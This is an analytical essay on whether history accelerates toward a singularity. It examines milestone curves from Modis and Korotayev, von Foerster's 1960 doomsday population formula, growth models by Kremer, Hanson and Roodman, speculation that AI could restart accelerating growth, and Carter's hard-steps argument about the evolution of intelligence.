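Modis's 2022 table mistakenly puts the invention of agriculture 19,200 years ago and techniques for starting fire 11,000 years ago. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev, who found the same date for agriculture in an earlier version, treats that date as a misprint. Exchanging the two labels leaves the curve unchanged, because it depends only on the dates. It seems best to read Modis's numbers simply as a record of how often milestones occur.

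### A curve that reaches infinity in 2029

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did this for the version of the list that Kurzweil used, which leaves out the Big Bang. He turned each gap into a rate by dividing one year by it, then looked for the simple curve that fitted best:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 - t)

Here t is the calendar year and the rate is in milestones per year. The fit has an R squared of 0.999, so the formula accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the rate.

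This curve is hyperbolic, though Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential. An exponentially growing quantity doubles in equal periods of time and never reaches infinity, while a hyperbolically growing one doubles whenever the time left before a fixed date halves, and becomes infinite at that date. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29, one per century in 1829, and an infinite rate in 2029. Korotayev points out that a few pages after the graph of milestones, Kurzweil's book has a drawing of a hyperbolic curve to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity, but Kurzweil didn't connect the two.

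Korotayev then fitted a curve to a list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled in Moscow without knowing of Modis's work. Panov's list has 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. The best-fitting curve was almost the same, with a constant of 1.886, an end date of 2027 and an R squared that also rounds to 0.999.

Korotayev reads the date as a turning point after which change slows down, not as a moment when anything becomes infinite. His reason is that world population followed a similar curve for centuries and left it in the early 1970s. He thinks the slowdown has already begun, and events since 1995 give him some support. Starting from the Internet, his formula puts the next milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, and it would be hard to name four events on that scale. But the fit itself shows no turning point, so evidence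 for one has to come from elsewhere, such as the population and economic growth figures he cites.

### Why a list of great events produces a hyperbola

Imagine a historian with no theory of acceleration who wants a short list that covers a very long time. She picks events from 8,000, 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years ago. The gaps are 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years, so each gap is half the age of the event that begins it. In general, if each event is r times as old as the one before, then

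gap = (1 - r) × age

rate = 1 / ((1 - r) × age)

This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity when the age is zero, which is the present. A constant of 2.054 means that 1 / (1 - r) = 2.054, so r is about 0.51, and each event on the list is about half as old as the last. Strictly, the ages run back from 2029 rather than from today, but this barely changes most of them. The age of agriculture, 11,000 years, changes by about a quarter of 1 per cent. The exact end date therefore depends on the last few events.

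Even a list that follows the rule only loosely can have a high R squared. Suppose somebody picks events so that each is between a quarter and three quarters as old as the one before, with every value in that range equally likely. A list as long as Modis's would typically have an R squared of about 0.997. The rates on his list differ by a factor of about a hundred million, whereas the random choices can shift them relative to one another by a factor of three at most. Over such a wide range, almost any list that becomes more detailed towards the present will seem to follow a law.

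We would expect lists of milestones to crowd toward the present, because we know more about recent events and they affect us more. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern in 2006, with intervals that halved at each step of human history, and asked whether it might just reflect how people allocate memory to the past. A person might remember yesterday by the hour, last month by the day and childhood by the year, even if their life hasn't sped up.

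Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, pointed out that the line on Kurzweil's graphs heads towards "now" whenever somebody draws it, because the horizontal axis measures time before the present on a logarithmic scale. A scholar in an earlier century who listed the events that seemed important at the time could have drawn much the same line, ending in his or her own day.

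Earlier calculations fit this suspicion fairly well. Korotayev reports that in 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated two dates, 1921 and 2025. In 2001 Sergey Grinchenko, using another list and method, got 1981. Panov's own method, which he presented in 2003, gave 2004. All of these dates except Adams's second fall within about twenty years of the year they were calculated.

Modis raises the same doubt in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025). He recalls being told that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will have heard of Facebook in a thousand years. He concedes that fading memory alone could produce the exponential pattern of his milestones. But he argues that the most important events should still be remembered, and that his forecasts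 depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any.

This is a fair defence of the recent dates, but it discards most of the evidence for a cosmic trend. If the list can be trusted to be complete only for the last six milestones, the pattern covers about five hundred years of human history, and the billions of years before that add very little support.

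The acceleration may still be real. Population, economic output and computing power have all grown faster in recent centuries than in the Stone Age, and we can measure them without deciding which events count as milestones. The objection is only that the curve's shape, however well it fits, is not evidence of a law, because we would expect the same shape without one.

### What a second list adds

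Korotayev was very skeptical of these lists at first, but he began to take them seriously when Modis's and Panov's, compiled independently, gave nearly the same formula. He compared their references and found no sources in common. Modis relied on works in English, while Panov relied mostly on works by Russian scientists.

The agreement rules out one person's peculiar tastes as the source of the curve, but both people could share a habit of dividing the recent past more finely. Geologists in Russia and the West use the same eras, which are longer the further back they go, and historians in both places know more about the last five centuries than about any five centuries of the Bronze Age. If the habit is common, two independent lists are about as likely to agree because of it as they are because of a law of acceleration, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

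The contents of the lists are more revealing than their spacing. If the history of life contained a series of distinct jumps, two careful people should find mostly the same ones. Modis and Panov agree about some, including agriculture and the Renaissance. But between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, and Panov has no counterpart for either. Korotayev himself calls the correlation over this period really weak, and takes the weakness as proof that the lists are independent. But we would also expect a weak correlation if each man had filled in the timeline at a similar density with whatever events seemed suitable.

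A better test would set the criterion for a milestone before choosing the events. For example, researchers could ask specialists to rate events from randomly chosen periods without telling them the purpose. They could also collect lists that scholars wrote in 1700, 1800 and 1900 and check whether the events in each list accelerate hyperbolically toward the date it was written.

### The early universe slowed down

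Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, found that cosmic development slowed down for billions of years before the acceleration on Earth began. He listed the stages in which quarks, nuclei, atoms, stars and galaxies formed, and the rate of new stages fell to a tenth with each tenfold increase in the time since the Big Bang. Kurzweil's epochs, by contrast, form a single acceleration that begins with atoms.

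The slowdown is well understood. More elaborate structures could form only as the universe cooled, and it cooled more and more slowly. But the slowdown is a serious problem for the idea of a single accelerating trend. Korotayev's table has six transitions in the first second, while Modis groups the whole beginning into one milestone, "Big Bang and associated processes". If Modis had listed those six separately, his list would have begun with changes faster than any since.

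The cosmic fit has an R squared of 0.999996, which "seems too good" according to the paper. Each stage lasted so much longer than everything before it that its start was close to time zero relative to its length. A stage that ends at time T therefore lasts for about T and has its midpoint at about T/2. Its rate is about 1/T, or 0.5 divided by the midpoint. Korotayev plotted the rates against the midpoints and got a constant of 0.549. Any series of stages that grow so rapidly in length would give nearly the same result, so the close fit adds no evidence for the slowdown beyond what the physics of cooling already provides.

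### Modis tests the exponential

Modis never accepted Kurzweil's conclusion. He fitted two curves to his complexity values, plotting them against the number of the milestone instead of its date. One was exponential. The other was bell-shaped, the rate of growth of an S-shaped (logistic) curve that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Both fitted the past about equally well, except that the exponential overestimated the latest value. They gave very different dates for the next milestones:

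| Milestone | Exponential curve | Bell-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

If a curve is exponential in the number of milestones, the gaps between them shrink by a constant ratio, so plotted against calendar time it is the same hyperbola. If Modis's exponential had continued, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2022. For a symposium in 2021, Modis reported that none of the five milestones had come. He wrote that there had been many small ones, "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy".

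This was a proper test because the exponential predicted dates and could be proved wrong. Its weakness is that Modis also judged the result. Somebody else might have counted the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing or the advances in machine learning around 2012 as milestones. But even a generous judge could not have found the endless series of revolutions that the exponential required before 2022, so the prediction failed.

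Neither curve shows what the next milestone will be, or whether it will be good or bad. Boyer had added two future events to his list without dating them. In the first, human activities devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear. Modis noted that some scientists might find these a better match for 2033 and 2078 than an approaching technological singularity.

### Artificial intelligence as milestone fourteen

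In a 2025 paper, Modis identified AI, which he dates to 2023, as his next milestone. The paper drops the events before humans and fits the same bell-shaped curve to 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He drew them from 128 events, including 25 from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. AI arrived ten years earlier than the bell-shaped curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the exponential had. Modis (2026) uses the same 14 milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* and again expects the next one around 2050.

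Counting AI as a major milestone is reasonable, but its date is more debatable. Modis dates events by when society began to feel their effects, which suits 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Someone who dated AI by the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition would get a gap of 17 years after the Internet instead of 28, which is almost exactly what Korotayev's hyperbola requires. Whether the milestones fit a runaway curve or one that is levelling off can therefore depend on the year chosen for a single event.

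The assumption of equal importance also causes more trouble here than anywhere else. Modis defends it by arguing that each milestone was transformative enough to reshape what followed, and he calls the method a heuristic rather than a precise measure. But the main disagreement about AI is whether it will matter about as much as the Internet or far more than everything else on the list, and Modis assumes the first answer before he calculates anything.

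The fit itself looks good, with an R squared of 0.980. It uses only thirteen points, because the complexity of AI depends on when the next milestone comes. The curve has three adjustable constants, and by Modis's own account the six latest milestones largely determine the forecasts. The most recent gaps, from the dates in the 2026 paper and his forecasts for the major milestones, are as follows:

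| Milestone | Year | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2023 | 27 (forecast) |
| Unknown | 2050 (forecast) | 35 (forecast) |

In the whole list, which goes back to the domestication of fire, no gap between milestones is longer than the one before it, so there is no decline in the data. The fitted curve peaks at milestone 13.71, after the last point used in the fit, and its fall after that comes entirely from the choice of a bell-shaped curve. An earlier preprint, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, put AI at the beginning of the downward trend, while the 2026 paper puts it at the curve's highest point.

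Modis bases his choice of a bell curve on what happens when cream is poured into coffee. The cup is simple at first, with the cream on top, most complex when the cream forms swirls, and simple again once everything is mixed. He argues that human society follows the same course as its entropy rises. But a cup of coffee left to itself settles into equilibrium, whereas the Earth keeps receiving energy from the Sun and shedding waste heat into space. The comparison gives a reason to expect complexity to decline eventually, perhaps when the Sun dies, but no reason to expect a decline this century.

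A milestone in 2050 would not confirm the decline either. It would come 27 years after AI, and AI came 28 years after the Internet, so anyone who expected the pace to stay the same would have made the same forecast. On Modis's curve, the gaps first become clearly longer after 2050, with the following milestone in about 2085, when someone other than Modis will have to decide what counts as one.

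## The population curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

Counting people takes much less judgement than choosing milestones, so world population gives a cleaner test of whether history is accelerating towards a particular date. In the best-known attempt, *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, calculated that if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

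### Growth that speeds itself up

A population whose members always reproduce and die at the same rates grows exponentially. Most real populations slow down as they become crowded, like fruit flies in a milk bottle, and level off. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that human beings are different because they can communicate. Animals that can't do so compete with one another for food, but people can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect a single player in a game against nature. If a bigger coalition plays better, the growth rate should rise with the number of people, N:

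growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

Here a and k are constants. If k is 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The equation leads to a formula for the population at any date t:

N = K / (t0 - t)^k

The population becomes infinite at t0, which von Foerster and colleagues called doomsday. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the values that fitted best:

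- t0 = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
- K = 1.79 × 10^11, give or take 0.14 × 10^11
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola, like the ones Korotayev fitted to milestones. Each doubling therefore takes about half the time remaining until the curve reaches infinity. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doubling should have taken about 34 years and the one after it about 17.

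Von Foerster and colleagues also claimed that, with the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Such early predictions would count in the curve's favour, since most milestone curves give end dates soon after the calculation is made. But Charlemagne had no estimates of world population, and the figures for his time are modern reconstructions.

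The formula also puts the first human, a lone "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, although the universe is less than 14 billion years old. Von Foerster and colleagues mention this as a joke, and they warn that the formula breaks down in the remote past because it assumes a population whose members can communicate. They don't say when the curve began to apply.

### How seriously they meant it

The exact day was a joke too, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate of 2026.87 had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so its decimals are meaningless. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster did not really believe that the human population would become infinite in 66 years.

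Von Foerster defended the mathematics and never publicly admitted to joking. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern describes what he found in von Foerster's papers. *Science* sent von Foerster a reader's letter that it planned to publish, and he wrote a withering reply. He then learned that the letter was itself a joke and had to rewrite his reply in a hurry. In an earlier draft of the article, humanity would "choke" to death rather than be squeezed to death.

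Von Foerster and colleagues made a serious argument for lowering birth rates. They thought technology would keep everyone fed, so famine would not stop the growth and people would have to stop it themselves. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, by reducing the average family to slightly more than two children. Their forecast described what would happen without such a change.

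### When the formula failed

The table compares the formula with modern estimates of world population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the formula's estimates were too low. In SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), MacEachern writes that it did better than most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s, and that the world's population began to fall below its estimates in about 1993. But the United Nations' 1958 projection of about 6.3 billion people for 2000 was much closer to the actual population than the formula's 6.9 billion.

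The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before the total did. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, puts peak growth at 2.1 per cent in 1968, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) gives 2.3 per cent in 1963. The formula predicted only about 1.6 or 1.7 per cent for those years, so the population was growing faster than predicted. By 1980 the formula predicted 2.1 per cent, but actual growth had dropped to about 1.8. The population was already above the curve, however, and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. Anyone watching only the total would have gone on thinking the formula worked for well over a decade after the process behind it had changed.

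Critics immediately raised a simpler objection, repeated in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026), that a population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. The formula becomes implausible much sooner than that. Kenya was among the fastest-growing countries ever recorded around 1980, when births exceeded deaths by about 4 per cent of its population a year. Under the formula, the whole world's population grows faster than that from about 2002.

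Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the population a month before doomsday at about 8.3 billion. Even if we move t0 to the latest date within the forecast's margin of error, in 2032, and keep the other constants the same, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, about four times that number.

The economic demographer Dean Spears told Popular Science that von Foerster had misunderstood where the growth came from. The population grew because fewer children were dying, thanks to sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease, not because people were having more children than before. Such a fall in deaths can happen only once, because a death rate cannot go below zero. Parents also tend to have fewer children once most of them survive.

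### Two thousand years or three hundred

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) re-examines population growth using estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plots one divided by the population instead of the population itself. This turns a hyperbola into a straight line that slopes down to zero, so a reader can see where hyperbolic growth begins and ends.

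The population curve that reaches infinity in our own century begins only around 1700. Before about 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, and the population took some three thousand years to triple. Growth then sped up gently, following a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in about 3130 and given the world about 0.8 billion people today. Around 1700 the speed of growth quadrupled, and until about 2000 the population followed a new hyperbola that would reach infinity in 2030.

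Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. Whatever the cause, his result makes the original formula much less convincing. The pattern lasted three centuries rather than two thousand years, and because those centuries saw an exceptional economic change, it looks more like a description of that change than a general rule about population.

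Yakovenko's forecast replaces the infinite spike with a rounded peak, using a formula from physics for quantities that approach zero and turn back. It gives a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030. But his own data series was at 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by at least 70 million a year, so it should have passed that maximum by about the end of 2025.

The decline he predicts is even harder to believe. His curve is close to symmetrical, so the population falls about as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion in 2062. It would have to shrink by an average of 75 million people a year, but only about 60 million people now die each year. More will die as the world ages, but without a catastrophe, births would still have to nearly stop. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Yakovenko's curve fits three centuries of data very well, but its shape after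 the peak comes from the mathematics he chose.

### From people to ideas and back

Von Foerster's coalitions were a vague mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a better one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas, which Collins (2013), in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential*, sets out plainly. They make a loop:

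1. More people have more ideas. An idea is also non-rival, which means that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. A million farmers can copy the same plough. So the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population.
2. Better technology feeds more people. In the world that Thomas Malthus described, families grow until the extra food is gone and everyone is back at subsistence. So the size of the population is proportional to the level of technology.
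3. Put together, these mean that the growth rate of the population is proportional to the population.

This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1. Kremer found that it described population growth reasonably well for most of history, until the middle of the twentieth century.

Michael Kremer also tested whether more people produce more ideas in a way that does not depend on the shape of any curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated groups of people who then had no contact for about ten thousand years. If the idea is right, the regions that began with more people should have developed more advanced technology. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is the order of their starting populations.

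There are 24 ways to rank four regions, so predicting the right order is some evidence for a theory. But the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so we would expect the same order even if population made no difference. The test favours Kremer's loop over theories in which neither population nor anything else about a region's size matters, but it does much less to distinguish the loop from the explanation based on crops and livestock.

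### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) read a similar record differently. He treated the history of world output as a sequence of exponential modes, each with a steady growth rate, separated by fairly quick changes. In his account, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial age. He thought the pattern weakly suggested that another mode might begin within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

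If growth is hyperbolic, it keeps speeding up, and the date when the curve reaches infinity can be calculated. On Hanson's account, the growth rate can stay constant for a very long time, and the curve doesn't show when the next jump will come. The steady growth of the past half century fits his account better. But he has only two jumps to learn from, and a description with several growth modes has more adjustable constants than a single hyperbola, so it should fit the data better whether or not it is true.

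In a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that estimates of population and output before modern times are too unreliable to show smooth acceleration. We know that growth was slow for thousands of years and rose sharply around the Industrial Revolution. A hyperbola fits that history, but so does a long period of slow growth followed by one great change, and the ancient data cannot show which is right.

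The sources of the data give Garfinkel good reason to worry. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background note for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, reports only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run. One, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, relies heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas for every date before 1500. The other, by the economist Brad DeLong, uses Kremer's population figures, which also rely on that atlas.

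DeLong had no direct income figures for much of the past, so he estimated them from population growth. Between about 1850 and 1950, world population grew faster when income per person was higher, and he assumed that the same relation held earlier. Hanson's series comes from DeLong. If population and output accelerate together in the ancient part of such a series, this is at least partly a result of that assumption. Equitable Growth, which hosts a version of DeLong's paper, reproduces his warning that estimates can agree without being correct.

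### A median date of 2047

David Roodman, an economist who worked at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful version of the argument. The earlier curves were smooth, but real history contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) added random changes in world output at every moment, so his model produces a range of possible futures. He fitted it to estimates that go back to 10,000 BC or earlier. Output eventually becomes infinite in nearly every simulated future, and the median year is 2047. A revised version, Roodman (2026), gives the same year.

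Roodman reports that most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions for them. If the model had the amount of randomness right, only about a fifth would, so the record is smoother than the model implies. One possible reason is that the ancient figures are reconstructions, which tend to leave out short-term fluctuations.

He does not think output will become infinite. When he adds natural resources to the model, the infinities disappear, and an explosion can turn into a collapse as resources run down. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of industrial growth suggest. He also points out that accelerating growth is easier to explain than constant growth, because a loop like Kremer's produces acceleration by itself, while constant growth requires two opposing forces to stay in balance.

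### The broken link, and how AI might replace it

Kremer's loop is weak at its second step, where extra output leads to extra people. For most of history, a good harvest meant more surviving children. During the twentieth century, parents in one country after another became richer and had fewer children. People still had ideas, and ideas still raised output, but growth in output stopped speeding up population growth.

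The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this is also why economic growth stopped accelerating. In *1960*, a Slate Star Codex post he credits largely to conversations with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he writes that the world economy's doubling time stopped getting shorter around 1960. Machines had taken over much of the work that extra people used to do, but "tractors can't invent things". A richer society could send more people to college, but it had no reliable way to turn its wealth into ever more inventors.

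Tom Davidson, who studied Roodman's model at Open Philanthropy, reaches a similar view with a more precise argument in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, a fixed number of researchers will produce slower and slower growth, and the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth constant. That would explain why growth has not sped up since about 1880. Growth speeds up again in the same models if extra output once more produces extra researchers.

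Alexander suggests that AI could do this, because it may "convert money into researchers". A society with more money could run more AI systems, which would make more discoveries, which would bring in more money. The systems would have to do the research themselves, though they would not have to be much cleverer than people. A tool that only helps human researchers is still limited by how many humans there are. Replying to a reader, Alexander gives the example of an AI that doubles a researcher's progress. If adding a second one cannot triple it, spending more money will not keep growth speeding up.

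This mechanism is coherent and explains both why the old acceleration stopped and what might restart it. But the population record does not show that it will restart. In the old loop, people found the ideas, so we can't tell from its history how quickly ideas would become harder to find if machines looked for them, or whether the need for experiments, factories and electricity would slow the machines down. Alexander expects some other bottleneck eventually, though he thinks things could become very strange first.

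### What the failed date refutes

The formula has failed as a description of human population, and so has the reasoning that a curve must continue because it has fitted for so long. It failed for the reason Popper gave: the trend depended on better-fed people having more surviving children, and that condition changed. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that they could extend their principle of "adequate technology" by three generations with considerable confidence. Technology did keep up, but they missed that the link between food and surviving children was already weakening.

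There is little sign that the forecast failed because people heeded it as a warning, though a defender might argue this. MacEachern notes that the world did roughly what von Foerster recommended, but Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen even without the coercive policies that fear of overpopulation inspired. Education, city life and contraception explain most of the decline.

The failure removes one argument that people sometimes give for the prediction that AI will speed up growth, that the whole of history points to a singularity in this century. Population followed such a trend for about three hundred years and then departed from it. The failure isn't much evidence against the prediction itself, because neither people who believe it nor people who reject it had reason to expect tens of billions of people in 2026, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It also doesn't refute Kremer's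 claim that more people produce more ideas, since only the link from output to population broke.

Roodman's 2047 is harder to test than von Foerster's date because it is a median, which leaves half the probability for later years. But growth in world output should show early whether the model is going wrong, just as population growth fell behind the formula long before total population did. Davidson reports that the model gives even odds of output growing by 30 per cent or more in a single year by 2043. Output now grows by about 3 per cent a year, so on that median path the rate has to rise roughly tenfold in seventeen years.

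## Whether evolution on Earth was bound to produce intelligence

The curves of population and milestones mostly concern one species. If intelligence is a cosmic trend, other living things should also tend towards it, given enough time. Biologists have looked for this tendency in fossils and in animals that evolved large brains independently. Physicists have looked for evidence in dates alone, by comparing how long intelligence took to appear with how long the Earth will stay habitable. Nobody has shown either that intelligence was bound to appear or that it was a fluke.

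### Rising complexity without a push

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the maximum complexity of organisms would increase over time even if evolution had no bias towards complexity. In *Full House* (1996), he compared evolution to a drunk staggering along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. Each step is as likely to take him towards the wall as away from it, but he can't walk through the wall, so he always ends up in the gutter. Life began near a similar limit, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own.

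Suppose 1,000 lineages start at the wall of minimum complexity, and each repeatedly moves one unit away from it or back at random. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 units from the wall and the farthest is about 34. After 10,000 steps, the figures are about 80 and 340. Both distances have risen tenfold without any drive towards complexity, so a rise in either is poor evidence of a drive.

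A better test is to compare ancestors with their descendants. In the early 1990s the biologist Daniel McShea did this for the backbones of several groups of mammals and found that complexity fell about as often as it rose. The same test can detect a drive where one exists. In 1998 John Alroy reported that new species of North American mammals were on average about 9 per cent larger than older species in the same genus.

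McShea later argued, with the philosopher Robert Brandon, that complexity does tend to rise by default. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), they proposed the zero-force evolutionary law, under which diversity and complexity tend to increase wherever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. By complexity they mean only how much an organism's parts differ from one another. The pickets of a new fence are alike, but the fence becomes more complex in this sense as one cracks and another loses its paint. Similarly, if an animal has two identical segments, and mutations randomly lengthen or shorten each by one unit per generation, the expected square of the difference in their lengths after t generations is 2t.

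In 2013 Leonore Fleming and McShea tested the idea on laboratory fruit flies, which face much weaker selection than wild ones. Mutant flies were more complex than normal flies, as the law predicts. But a fly with two mismatched wings is more complex than one with matching wings, and it probably flies worse. Neither the law nor Gould's random walk gives a reason to expect better brains, because a lineage can also become more complex by growing a more elaborate shell or root. Gould thought that if we could replay the history of life, human-like intelligence would almost certainly not appear again.

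### Clever animals on separate branches

We can't replay the history of life, but separate lineages sometimes evolve similar traits, which is called convergence. Eyes that form images, for example, have evolved about 40 times. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris collected many such cases and concluded in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like us was nearly inevitable on a planet like ours.

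New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, dolphins can recognise themselves in mirrors, and some octopuses carry coconut shells for shelter. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found no higher human mental ability that lacked a precursor in other animals.

Some of these cases are more independent than others. Apes and dolphins descend from a mammal that lived roughly 90 million years ago and already had a mammal's brain. The last common ancestor of apes and crows lived more than 300 million years ago. The octopus is the most independent case, because the ancestor it shares with us was probably a tiny marine worm. But all these animals inherited nerve cells, so they provide little evidence about planets where nothing like a nerve cell has evolved.

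The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argued in 2008 that none of this amounts to convergence on human-like intelligence, the kind that builds radio telescopes. He suggested that elephants who studied evolution might plot nose length over time and conclude that life tends towards trunks. If evolution generally tended to produce human-like intelligence, he argued, it should have done so on landmasses that were isolated for long periods. Australia, South America, Madagascar and New Zealand were each cut off for tens of millions of years, and no native animal there learned to make fire.

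This is good evidence against a rapid tendency, but not against a slow one. Suppose four isolated lands each had 50 million years to evolve human-like intelligence. If it took 50 million years on average on each land, the chance that none would produce it is about 2 per cent. If it took 500 million years, the chance is about 67 per cent. The Earth may have a billion years of complex life left, so even the slower rate would make intelligence very likely in the end.

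The fact that only one species evolved intelligence is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence was improbable. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that it must be improbable because it arose in only one of about 50 billion species. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes Carl Sagan's reply that many unlikely routes can add up to a likely result. The biochemist Christian de Duve, quoted in *Life, Intelligence and Multiverse* (Galántai, 2016), similarly pointed out that hundreds of millions of lottery draws will probably include a win, even though any one draw will probably lose.

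The first species to evolve intelligence will always find that no other has. Humans then spread across the world so quickly that other lineages had little time to catch up. Mills and colleagues suggest that our ancestors may even have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. It is therefore more useful to ask how long intelligence took to appear than how many species have evolved it.

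### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 Brandon Carter noticed an odd coincidence. Humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years in total. Evolution depends on mutation and selection, while the Sun's lifetime depends on its fuel, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be similar.

If intelligence usually evolved in far less time than stars last, Carter reasoned, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. It would be an unlikely coincidence if it usually took about as long as stars last. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do must do so before their star fails. Observers on those planets will find that it took a large part of the time available. Carter preferred this last explanation, which implies that intelligence is very rare.

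He supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, whose expected waiting times are longer than the planet's habitable life. With so rare an event, doubling the time available doubles the chance that it happens. So if a single hard step happens at all within a habitable window of length T, it is equally likely to happen at any point in the window. For n hard steps in order, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed, the share that have finished by time t is therefore

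(t/T)^n

On average, these planets finish at nT/(n + 1), which leaves

expected time remaining = T/(n + 1)

The gaps between the steps have the same average length, so the steps should be spread over the whole window.

In 1983, the Earth seemed to have about 5 billion of its 10 billion habitable years left, which suggests one hard step, and Carter allowed for two. Later climate models shortened the window, because the brightening Sun should make the Earth unfit for complex life long before the Sun's hydrogen runs out. If 5.5 billion years were available and 1 billion remain, then 5.5/(n + 1) = 1, where n is the number of hard steps. This gives n = 4.5, so the best estimate is four or five steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) preferred five, or six if life began on Mars, and thought anything from four to eight was reasonable.

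This estimate is very rough. With just one hard step, 18 per cent of successful planets would have a billion years or less left of their 5.5 billion, while with twelve, 9 per cent would still have a billion or more. How long complex life can last on Earth is also uncertain. Mills and colleagues cite models in which it survives for up to 1.9 billion more years, which would reduce the estimate to between two and three steps.

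We also can't use the formula to work out how improbable the steps were. Suppose that intelligence needs a single step, and that the average wait for it is as long as the habitable window. About 63 per cent of planets would then produce intelligence, and on those planets it would arrive, on average, 42 per cent of the way through the window. If the step were instead so rare that only one planet in a trillion completed it, intelligence would arrive on those planets, on average, 50 per cent of the way through. Someone with only one planet to study couldn't tell these situations apart, because the difference lies in how many planets fail, and those planets have no observers.

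The evolutionary record seems to support Carter's prediction about spacing. According to Mills and colleagues, the most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest.

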